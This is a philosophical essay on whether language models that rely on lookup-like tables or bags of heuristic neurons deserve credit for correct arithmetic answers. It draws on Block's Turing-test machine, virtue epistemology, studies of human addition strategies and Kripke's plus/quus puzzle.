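Right answers can also come from a process that seems to deserve no credit. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass a Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

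This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He considers the objection that no one could build it. There might be $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so a conversation of 100 such sentences would allow $10^{1500}$ combinations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence is nothing more than sensible behavior, and a possible machine that behaves sensibly without being intelligent is a counterexample to that claim.

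A machine that subtracts by looking up stored answers would be easy to build. It would need only 45,451 answers for numbers up to 300, and it would be more accurate than Llama3-8B. So we can't tell from accuracy on these problems whether a model calculates.

However, Block's argument doesn't support the demand for a single procedure. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. On his view, certain kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but intelligent behavior doesn't have to come from any one kind. His machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define but tentatively associates with abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

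His conclusion is also about intelligence, not knowledge. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 knows it. A machine with a complete table of subtractions would have at least a competence in recall, and its correct answers could be credited to that competence but not to an ability to subtract.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behavior and not in its internal processes. One could reply similarly about arithmetic that a table and a procedure differ in their behavior. The table has no entry for 301 - 68, which is outside its range, while someone who can subtract would solve it like any other problem. But this reply works only if the test goes beyond the stored cases, and Block's machine has a stored reply for every conversation that fits into the test. Within a table's range, one can tell the table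 from the procedure only by examining the process that produces the answers.

### Reasons to allow many parts

Many ordinary dispositions have no single basis. A rope can be strong enough to hold a climber even though none of its fibers could do so alone. Skills are similar. A batter needs different timing for fast and slow pitches, but we credit Jeter's hits to one ability because the movements serve the same task. We would do so even if his brain controlled them separately.

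Perception is a closer comparison, because it combines fallible evidence into one judgment. A person who sees that a cup is within reach relies on its apparent size, its shadow, the objects it partly hides and the difference between the images in her two eyes. Each of these cues can mislead. If two cues have independent errors with typical sizes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best weighted average of them has a typical error of

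$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

If the two cues have errors of 3 cm and 4 cm, their average is off by about 2.4 cm, less than the error of either cue alone. We normally say that this person knows where the cup is, and we credit her eyesight.

The comparison also helps answer the complaint that a bag of heuristics has no general explanation. The cues agree because they all depend on the position of the same cup. Similarly, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 and one for results that end in 8 both support 158 because the result of 226 - 68 has both properties. The general explanation of the model's successes would then be that the model has many parts, each part tends to respond to a property of the right answer, and few other numbers have all these properties. This explains more than a list of correct answers would, but it applies only to the extent that the neurons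 respond correctly.

A defender of unity could count the rule by which vision weighs its cues as a single procedure. By that standard, a bag of heuristics is also unified, because Llama combines its neurons' contributions in the same way for every arithmetic problem, by adding them. However, this adding can't be what gives the model the ability to subtract in particular, since the model also adds contributions when it completes recipes and poems. That ability must come from the parts and how they fit together.

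The parts also apply to arithmetic problems that the model never stored. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 is relevant to 4,216 subtractions, whether or not they occurred in the training text. Block's machine has no comparable parts, so it would have no reply if the judge could type a sentence that the programmers had left out.

### Between a stored table and a written procedure

So a bag of heuristics shares some features with Block's machine and others with an algorithm that someone could write down. The table compares all three for subtractions with numbers up to 300.

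| | Stored table | Bag of heuristics | Column subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | 45,451 answers | About 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B | Differences of single digits and a rule for borrowing |
| What happens with a sum that nobody stored | No answer | Usually the right answer, if enough reliable neurons respond | The right answer, unless a step goes wrong |
| How the parts work together | Each entry works alone | Contributions add up, and some neurons may supply others | Each column uses the borrow from the one before |

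The bag is less compact than it looks from its small number of neurons. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has two keys and a value, and each of these is a list of 4,096 numbers. The 3,200 neurons therefore contain about 39 million adjustable numbers, far more than the 45,451 answers in the table. This comparison somewhat overstates the bag's size, because many of these neurons also help with other operations and probably with tasks unrelated to arithmetic. Still, it shows that we can't tell from size alone which system has captured more of what subtraction is.

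The kind of compression matters more than the amount. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways to shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have made the records much shorter by abbreviating recurring words. Only Kepler's laws improved anyone's understanding of the planets, because they captured how the observations depend on one another. Block makes much the same point about his machine. Its programmers could save much space by merging conversations that begin alike into a branching tree, but the machine would be no more intelligent.

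There are heuristic neurons that resemble each kind of compression. The multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 relies on a real relation between factors and products. The division neurons that respond to a few unrelated results are more like the stenographer's abbreviations. They may save space, but they group problems in a way that has no evident connection with division. The more a model's neurons resemble the one for 13, the further the model is from a stored table.

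Handling new cases also counts in favor of a bag of heuristics, but it isn't enough either. Block mentions that a smaller version of his machine could combine a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitates a psychiatrist. That program searches for key words, so if someone types a sentence about her father, it may reply with a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. This works on countless sentences that nobody stored, but Block still considers the program totally unintelligent.

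Llama's heuristics differ from Weizenbaum's tricks in that they track something about the right answer. The program's question about the father is suitable whatever the truth about him is, whereas a neuron for results that end in 8 helps only if the result does end in 8. Some of Llama's neurons are unreliable, but one that did no better than chance would contribute nothing to the model's accuracy.

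A bag of heuristics is closer to the written procedure when its parts are coordinated, because one fact can then explain many correct answers. If Llama's neurons only add their separate contributions, we need to know about each one to explain why a given answer is right. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are more coordinated. Those with the same period together represent a position on a circle, so a single description covers their behavior on all 10,000 sums tested. A bag with enough coordination of this kind would meet the conditions for an algorithm, and we would no longer need to ask whether it can be credited with the competence without being one.

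How a model learned its rules bears on the question, since training strengthens whatever helps the model predict text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* draws on a related argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who hold that a network's internal states have functions because training selected them for their effects, and that this is why we can speak of a state representing something correctly or incorrectly. This history helps answer the worry about coincidence. A neuron that promotes results ending in 8 is probably there because it improved the model's predictions.

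But training can also select a stored table. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 soon memorized every sum in its training set but did badly on all others. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. A general circuit had formed gradually alongside the memorized answers, and accuracy rose sharply when training removed those answers. The rise happened only when the researchers also penalized large weights, which favors simple solutions. Without that penalty, the network kept its table, which already gave the right answer to every training sum.

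Block goes further and denies that origins matter. He thinks his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers whose intelligence it could reflect, because its processing would be just as elementary. The same reasoning should apply to competence. If an accident produced an exact copy of Llama3-8B, the copy would have the same disposition to answer subtractions correctly, and Sosa's and Greco's definitions, as quoted above, would give no reason to treat it differently from the original. A learning history is good evidence that the parts work for a reason, but we still need to examine what they do.

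### How people add small numbers

If competence required a single procedure, many people would not be competent at simple sums. Children mix several methods. For 3 + 5, a child may count objects or fingers, count up in words from one of the numbers, or remember that the answer is 8. The psychologist Robert Siegler developed the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model with Christopher Shipley in 1995 to explain how people choose among such methods. In this model, the choice depends on how quickly and accurately each method produces an answer. As a child repeatedly gets a sum right by counting, they come to associate it with its answer and need to count less often.

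Psychologists long assumed that this mixture disappears with age. Adults take longer over simple additions when the total is larger, which researchers call the problem size effect. In most models of adult arithmetic, people always looked up the answer in memory, and answers to larger sums took longer to find, either because of how memory organizes them or because people practice those sums less.

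LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, challenged that assumption by examining how adults said they solved the sums as well as how long they took. They concluded that the effect comes mainly from a change of method. Participants more often worked out the answer, instead of remembering it, when the total was greater than 10. Such sums make up 36 of the 81 possible sums of two numbers from 1 to 9.

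Suppose, for example, that remembering an answer takes 0.8 seconds and working it out takes 1.5 seconds, whatever the total is. If people work out 10% of the small sums and 50% of the large ones, they will average 0.87 seconds on the small sums and 1.15 seconds on the large ones. The large sums will look harder to remember, although neither method is slower on them. An average over many sums can therefore suggest one gradual process when there are two. Averaging patching results over many prompts can mislead interpretability researchers in the same way.

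The psychologist Jamie Campbell says that skilled adults mainly retrieve answers from memory, but that even educated adults sometimes count or turn a sum into an easier one, such as 6 + 7 into 6 + 6 + 1. Campbell also suggests that a problem's format may influence which strategy people choose. If so, people resemble Llama-3-8B in this respect.

People's reports of how they calculate can sound sincere and still be wrong, as Claude's claim to have carried the 1 was. Some psychologists have proposed that adults count through very small sums so fast that they don't notice, and then report that they remembered the answer. If so, adults use procedures even more often than LeFevre and colleagues found.

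An adult remembers some sums and works out others, and we still don't doubt that she knows that 6 + 7 is 13. So a competence for addition need not consist of a single procedure. But counting and transforming can each find the answer alone, and an adult normally uses one method for each sum, whereas a heuristic neuron can't find any answer alone. Human arithmetic therefore shows that several procedures can make up one competence. It doesn't show that thousands of partial rules can, and perception is the better precedent for that.

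### The ability to check

People can also check and correct their answers, which a single forward pass seems unable to do. An adult who remembers that 6 + 7 is 13 can check it by counting up from 6, and if she ends at 14, she can tell that something has gone wrong and try again. Llama's overlapping neurons give it some protection against errors, because one neuron's contribution can outweigh another's. But nobody has found a step at which the model detects a disagreement among them and redoes the sum. To get a model to correct its arithmetic, Sun and colleagues had to train probes to identify which steps it should repeat.

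*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, gives this difference considerable weight. It describes a hierarchy of understanding with what it calls principled understanding at the top. A model reaches that level when it stops relying on memorized cases and finds a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs. The main example is the modular addition network after it has discarded its memorized table. Large language models have such circuits too, but they run them alongside memorized answers and shallow shortcuts, in a "motley mix" with little central control. The paper compares the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. People also rely on shortcuts, but they can override them and look for a few principles that cover many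 cases.

Beckmann and Queloz use the modular addition network, with its five circles, as their model of principled understanding, and later as a first example of the parallel mechanisms that make language models so strange. Both descriptions are fair, because the five circles work in parallel but all follow the same rule at different speeds. Having many parallel parts is a problem for understanding only when the parts don't follow from a common principle.

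A bad mechanism could also cause problems by overriding a good one. The paper cites research on syllogisms, where a model has a circuit that correctly follows an argument's logical form but also has mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible. The model is therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a valid argument about fruit. Something similar may happen in arithmetic if a sound procedure for a sum competes with a stored answer to a more common sum.

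None of this shows that Llama3-8B lacks a competence for subtraction. Sosa distinguishes between animal knowledge, which requires only an apt belief, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent view of how reliable that belief is. The ability to check a sum belongs with reflective knowledge. A child who remembers that 2 + 2 is 4 knows it before she can prove it. If a model's answer needs only the same sort of competence, the model can deserve credit for the answer even if it can't check it.

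Queloz and Beckmann (2026) similarly distinguish competence, which is a matter of what an agent succeeds in doing, from understanding, which is a matter of how its mind is organized. On this division, one can reasonably require a single compact procedure for principled understanding, but not for competence. They think we care about understanding because it is a quick guide to robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. We can rarely test a pilot or a doctor in every situation that might arise, so we look for signs that they understand what they are doing.

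Correct answers are weaker evidence of a general method in a language model than in a person. A person who subtracts several pairs of three-digit numbers correctly almost certainly has a general method, and can probably manage four digits with a little more time. A model may get the same answers using methods that work only in the range where it learned them. If Llama3-8B correctly subtracts numbers up to 300, we have good reason to trust it with other numbers in that range, but much less reason to trust it with numbers above 999, which it reads as several tokens.

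## How partial a competence can be before credit lapses

A child who can subtract only numbers below 1,000 still deserves credit for working out that 226 - 68 is 158. Language models also have limits, but theirs are stranger, and some might be reason to deny a model credit even for its correct answers.

A competence can be partial in at least four ways. It can cover a narrow range of inputs. After extra training on numbers of up to 15 digits, Llama-3.2-1B added such numbers well but failed on almost all numbers a digit or two longer. It can be unreliable within its range, as when Llama-3-8B gets 16% of its multiplications wrong. It can depend on the format, as when Llama-3-8B multiplies much better in Python code than in symbols. And it can contribute little to a particular success. When Qwen3-32B wrote out long additions step by step, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result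 of its working, so its ability to carry out those steps explains few of the correct answers.

Sosa and Greco hold that credit depends on what explains a success, so a competence that explains little of a success gets little credit for it. A narrow range, a high error rate or trouble with some formats threatens the credit for a correct answer only if it shows that something other than the competence produced the answer.

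### Two people with the same score

Suppose that Ana and Ben each add pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and each gets 91% right. Ana uses the ordinary column method, but her attention slips on 9% of the sums, whatever the numbers. Ben never slips, but he learned to carry from a column only if its own two digits add up to 10 or more. He therefore misses the carry when the digits add up to 9 and a carry from the previous column makes 10. For 147 + 255, he adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. He then adds 4, 5 and 1, writes 0 and carries nothing, so he gets 302 instead of 402.

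Ben therefore fails on every sum with a chain of carries, where a column that totals 9 receives a carry and has to pass it on. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases. The tens column receives a carry in 45% of sums and the hundreds column in 49.5%, so a chain passes through the tens in 4.5% of sums and through the hundreds in 4.95%. Both happen in 0.45%, so the total is

$$0.045 + 0.0495 - 0.0045 = 0.09$$

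This is exactly Ana's error rate, but the two scores mean different things.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45, asked 100 times | About 91 right | 100 right |
| 147 + 255, asked 100 times | About 91 right | 0 right |
| All pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 | 91% right | 91% right |

Ben's score also depends heavily on the test. If the numbers had up to ten digits, he would get only about 65% right, because more of the sums would contain a chain, even though he would be no worse at adding.

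Ana and Ben both answer 68 for 23 + 45, and both deserve credit. Ana might have slipped, but her method explains her answer. Ben took the same steps and was in no danger of going wrong. Ana also deserves credit for answering 402 for 147 + 255, for the same reason. If Ben writes 402, he was merely lucky, because he must have made a second mistake that cancelled the first.

A model that always outputs the token with the highest logit gives the same answer to the same prompt, so strictly speaking it can't be like Ana. The nearest equivalent would be a model whose errors are unrelated to any property of the numbers and move to different sums when the wording changes slightly. Mistral and Gemma look more like Ben, because they rarely get a first digit wrong unless the tens digits add up to 9. Unlike Ben, they usually get the difficult cases right too.

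A high score can even come from no competence at all. Adler's *Reliabilist Justification as a Good Truth-Ratio* (2005) describes a factory worker, Smith, who stamps every part "OK" while he plays a video game. Smith knows that this makes him right 999 times in 1,000, more often than his colleague Jones, who carefully checks each part with a detector. Arithmetic tests can have the same weakness. Half of the whole-number divisions that Nikankin and colleagues used have the answer 0, so a machine that printed 0 every time would score 50% on them. It would deserve no credit for its correct answers, because its output doesn't depend on the numbers.

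### How often a competence has to succeed

Many philosophers nevertheless require a minimum success rate. John Turri, in *Unreliable Knowledge* (2015), finds near-total agreement among epistemologists that knowledge must come from a reliable ability. William Alston, for example, counts a process as reliable only if considerably more than half of the beliefs it produces are true. Sosa's 2007 definition of a competence likewise requires success to be at least highly likely in normal conditions. By Alston's standard, Llama3-8B is reliable at all four operations, while Pythia-6.9B is not reliable at subtraction, since it gets 4% of its subtractions right.

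Such thresholds conflict with how we give credit in sport. Ted Williams, whom Turri considers the best hitter in baseball history, never averaged more than .407 in a season, so he failed about six times in ten even at his best. The hockey player Alexander Ovechkin scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots between 2005 and 2010, about one in eight. We don't attribute these successes to luck. Turri adds the case of an eleven-month-old who lets go of the couch and takes his first two steps. The steps are his achievement, even though he would usually fall.

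One could reply that the threshold depends on the task. Greco and Sosa independently suggested this reply to Turri, though they didn't necessarily endorse it. In baseball, a batter who succeeds 40% of the time is reliable, but a fielder must succeed well over 90% of the time. In basketball, 40% is reliable for three-point shots, but free throws require about 80%. Turri answers that this reply gives up the original claim, because a process that usually fails could then count as reliable.

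He is right about the original claim, but a standard that varies with the task is still useful. It must be based on something other than the rates that performers happen to achieve, or every performer could be given a standard it meets. One basis is what makes success difficult. A batter faces a pitcher who is trying to get him out, so a batter who gets a hit 40% of the time is a star. Nobody is trying to make a model get 12 × 13 wrong, so arithmetic is more like fielding, and a model that got 40% of products right would be a poor multiplier.

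Turri thinks knowledge requires ability but not reliable ability. He argues that knowledge is an intellectual achievement and that achievements in general can come from unreliable abilities, and he sees no special reason to treat knowledge differently. The usual worry is that success through an unreliable ability must be lucky. Turri replies that someone can be lucky to have succeeded through ability without having succeeded just by luck.

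Turri suggests that an ability has to beat chance. If there are 100 possible diagnoses, guessing gives the right one 1% of the time, so a doctor who is right 30% of the time has considerable ability. He thinks philosophers overlook such cases because they picture a question with two possible answers, where beating chance means being right more than half the time. A subtraction question such as "What is 226 - 68?" also has many possible answers. A machine that always answered 0, the most common result, would be right on 0.7% of the subtractions up to 300. Pythia is right on about six times as many, so it may have a slight ability to subtract.

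Turri's argument doesn't commit him to saying that an ability as slight as Pythia's at subtraction can produce knowledge. He proposes that knowledge must come from abilities that are either reliable or trustworthy, and that an ability can be trustworthy if it does much better than both chance and the available alternatives. Pythia's subtraction doesn't meet that standard, because a calculator is available and does better.

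*Reliabilism Defended* (Tolly 2021) and *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to Turri, both reject Turri's arguments. Turri himself discusses a case in which someone learns from inside information that a lottery ticket has a 30% chance of winning, guesses that it will win, and is right. The guess was much better than a random one, but the person didn't know that the ticket would win. Turri points out that a reliability requirement doesn't solve this problem either, since people don't know that a ticket will lose even when the odds against it are 999,999 to 1. This shows that reliability isn't sufficient for knowledge, but it doesn't show that reliability is unnecessary.

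The sporting examples are better evidence about credit than about knowledge. A batter gets credit for a hit even if he misses the next three pitches, but people want knowledge partly so that they can rely on it. If that difference matters, a model could deserve credit for a correct answer without knowing the answer. Sosa and Greco would have to reject this, because they explain knowledge as success creditable to ability.

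### What it means to know part of how to add

People also say that someone partly knows how to do something, or knows how to do it better than someone else. Knowledge of facts doesn't seem to work this way. Gilbert Ryle observed in 1949 that a boy can't partly know that Sussex is an English county. Some philosophers conclude from this that knowing how can't be a kind of factual knowledge.

In *Know-How and Gradability*, Pavese (2017) argues that know-how only appears to come in degrees. In her example, Gianni knows one recipe for tagliatelle al ragù and teaches John how to knead the pasta but not how to make the sauce. John knows in part how to make the dish because he knows part of an answer to the question of how to make it, and he knows that part completely.

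The parts of a task depend on the method used to do it. One person might sort a list of names by repeatedly picking out the alphabetically first name left, while another puts neighboring pairs in order until the list is sorted. Ben lacks one piece of the column method, the rule for a total that reaches 10 only because of a carry. The Clock algorithm has no carrying step, so a model that used it could not have that gap. Researchers therefore need to know how a model adds before they can say which part of addition it has mastered.

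On this view, partial competence can be enough for full credit. John deserves full credit for good dough because making it requires only what he knows. Ben likewise deserves full credit for 23 + 45 because it involves no carrying.

Pavese also discusses cases where people differ in how well they know how to do something. The baseball pitcher Mariano Rivera finished games with essentially one pitch, a cut fastball, but knew how to finish them better than anybody else. So knowing more methods for a task doesn't always mean knowing how to do it better, and a model with several ways to add is not necessarily better at adding than a model with one.

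Ana is a harder case for Pavese. She knows every part of the column method, so her slips don't make her knowledge of how to add partial. Zhang (2022), in *Gradable know-how*, argues that reliability matters in a way Pavese leaves out. He imagines four species that are familiar with the same way of hitting a baseball. One has no arms, and the others have arms of different strengths, so their best success rates are 0%, 12%, 40% and 87%. Zhang thinks they still differ in how well they know how to hit a ball.

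Zhang measures what one can expect from a natural group at its best, not what an individual achieves. Ana's slips therefore don't count against her if people in general can add more carefully. Zhang leaves open how to choose the group, and the right choice for a language model is unclear. If the group contains only copies of Llama3-8B, the model's errors in multiplication limit how well it knows how to multiply. If it contains all language models, those errors may be like Ana's slips and not count against the model.

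In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock gives another reason to think that knowing how really comes in degrees. People learn to cook by cooking, which seems to require that they already know how to cook. If knowing how comes in degrees, a beginner can use a little of it to gain more. The gradual growth of Pythia's heuristic neurons during training fits this picture, though a supporter of Pavese could say that the model was acquiring one part after another.

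### Plus and quus

Instead of saying that Ben adds imperfectly, one could say that he has mastered a different operation, which gives 302 for 147 and 255. Saul Kripke raised a puzzle of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Barman and colleagues apply it to language models. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

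$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so the skeptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer, given what you meant.

Llama-3.2-1B's correct answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a function defined only for numbers of up to 15 digits. The model could therefore have partial competence in addition or nearly full competence in the limited function.

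One reply is that meaning depends on what a person would answer, not only on past answers. If you would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, you mean plus. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by asking it to add longer numbers. Llama-3.2-1B gets almost all of these sums wrong, so by this standard it was never adding.

Kripke answered that human dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and some regularly forget to carry. If their dispositions determined which function they meant, their systematic mistakes would be correct answers for that function. That view would therefore imply that no human being means addition either.

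Kripke objected to settling what people mean by appealing to what they would answer if they had unlimited time and memory and made no mistakes. He argued that "no mistakes" already assumes they mean addition, since 125 is a mistake if they mean quus. With a model, researchers can at least remove some obstacles without supplying the rule. For example, labels marking the columns helped Qwen3-0.6B with longer numbers, though the labels didn't show how to carry. Still, the skeptic could propose a function that differs from addition only for even longer numbers.

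Kripke's answer was that an extension of a rule is correct if it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues note that a speaker constantly takes part in this practice, while a model being tested is checked only against a fixed set of past judgments. They add that the practice determines which answers are correct but not what capacity produces them.

Choosing between partial competence at addition and full competence at a bounded task confuses what counts as a mistake with what the model can do. People who give a model addition problems want the correct sums, so a wrong answer to a 16-digit problem is a mistake in addition. What the model can do depends on its mechanism. If that mechanism works only for numbers of up to 15 digits, the model has a bounded competence, which makes it partly competent at addition.

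### Defining the failures away

If we credit agents with bounded competences, we again risk drawing the boundary around whatever an agent happens to get right. Ben, for instance, would be perfect at "addition without chains of carries". Turri considers a similar claim, that Williams is reliable after all because he can be relied on to get a hit four times in ten. Turri replies that this only restates his own view, since the ability still fails most of the time.

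Sosa accepts narrow competences but thinks less of them. In an interview with Marshall (2016) in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he says that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be superbly reliable but have "an unimpressive competence". Narrowing the domain thus makes a competence more reliable but less admirable. The archer would still hit those targets through her own skill.

Sosa's archer also chooses her shots, and he compares her to a hunter, who should shoot when she is likely enough to succeed and otherwise hold back. Ben doesn't hold back when he sees a chain of carries, so he can't claim the perfect record of someone who attempts only the other sums. This suggests that we can narrow a competence to exclude certain cases only if the agent declines to attempt them. But this condition is unfair to agents who can't decline. In competitive archery, as Sosa notes, the archer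 has to shoot when her turn comes. A model that has to continue "226 - 68 =" with a single token is in much the same position.

Another possible constraint is that a competence's boundaries must fall where the mechanism changes. For Llama 3, a boundary between 999 and 1,000 would pass, because larger numbers span several tokens that the model has to coordinate. Ben's boundary would fail, because he applies the same rule to 147 + 255 as to any other sum, and there it gives the wrong result. He therefore has an imperfect competence in addition rather than a perfect competence in something narrower.

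This constraint works less well for a bag of heuristics. Different problems activate different sets of neurons, so almost any boundary would coincide with some change in the mechanism. The constraint could also split a competence that we normally treat as one. An adult who remembers 2 + 2 but works out 6 + 7, for example, would have two separate competences.

A boundary should also predict failures that weren't used to draw it. Researchers could draw a boundary from half of the subtractions up to 300 and test it on the other half. A rule about digit totals or the number of tokens might predict many of the failures in the second half, while a list of the failures in the first half would predict none of them. This test doesn't require a full account of the mechanism, and it works for a bag of heuristics too. By itself, though, it would allow Ben's boundary, which predicts his failures perfectly.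 It works best when people's interests determine the task, here addition, and the test is used only to find how far the competence extends within that task.

### Competences that are absent or blocked

A pianist in thick gloves plays badly, but she hasn't lost her skill. Zhang discusses a subtler case from John Bengson and Marc Moffett. Louis, a mathematician, knows an algorithm for finding any digit of π, but no human could live long enough to reach digit number $10^{46}$. Zhang concludes that Louis has the mathematical skill, although he lacks the overall ability to finish within a lifetime.

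A model's failure may likewise show that a competence is absent, or only that something about the prompt blocks it. Llama-3-8B gets hundreds of products right in code that it gets wrong in symbols. The code doesn't give the product, so the model must have some way to find it that it doesn't use when prompted with symbols. Ben, by contrast, would fail on 147 + 255 however the problem was worded, because he doesn't have the correct rule.

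A test for a competence must not supply that competence. Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one, as Naganna and colleagues did, may also copy the answer. If the model then succeeds, this is weaker evidence that it had the competence but couldn't use it than if it had succeeded after the question was reworded.

Calling a competence "blocked" could also excuse every failure. The normal conditions in Sosa's account limit this excuse by setting what Gómez Alonso calls a threshold for competence. Someone who can play the piano only in one room falls short of it. Ordinary symbols are about as normal as conditions get for multiplication, so Llama-3-8B's trouble with them counts against its competence more than trouble with an unusual riddle would. The model still deserves credit for the products it gets right in code.

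### When a competence explains little of a success

Philosophers disagree about how much of a success a competence must explain for a person to deserve credit. In one example, a driver passes through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. His belief that it is a barn is true, and his eyesight helped him form it. Greco denies that the driver deserves credit, because other factors explain too much of why he is right. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that this account has trouble with young children who learn from what others tell them. Much of the explanation for such a child's true belief lies with the speaker, but we still want to say that the child knows.

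Sosa holds that partial credit is enough, which helps explain how the child can know. But the driver's eyesight also explains part of his success, so Sosa needs another reason if he wants to deny the driver knowledge. How much of the success is due to competence doesn't seem to settle either case. What the credit is for may matter more. A child who repeats that 12 × 13 is 156 deserves credit for understanding and trusting a good source, but not for multiplying.

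The same distinction applies when researchers copy activations from a code run into a symbol run, which then outputs 156. If the activations already carried the answer, the code run gets credit for multiplying, and the symbol run only for turning the answer into a token.

Ablation can show roughly how much a group of neurons contributes to a model's correct answers. When Feucht and colleagues removed the 28 addition neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, the model lost most of its correct answers, so those answers must have depended on the neurons. The remaining correct answers didn't depend on them, but the neurons may still have contributed to those answers in the intact model. Similarly, two people who push a stalled car can share the credit for moving it even if either could have done it alone.
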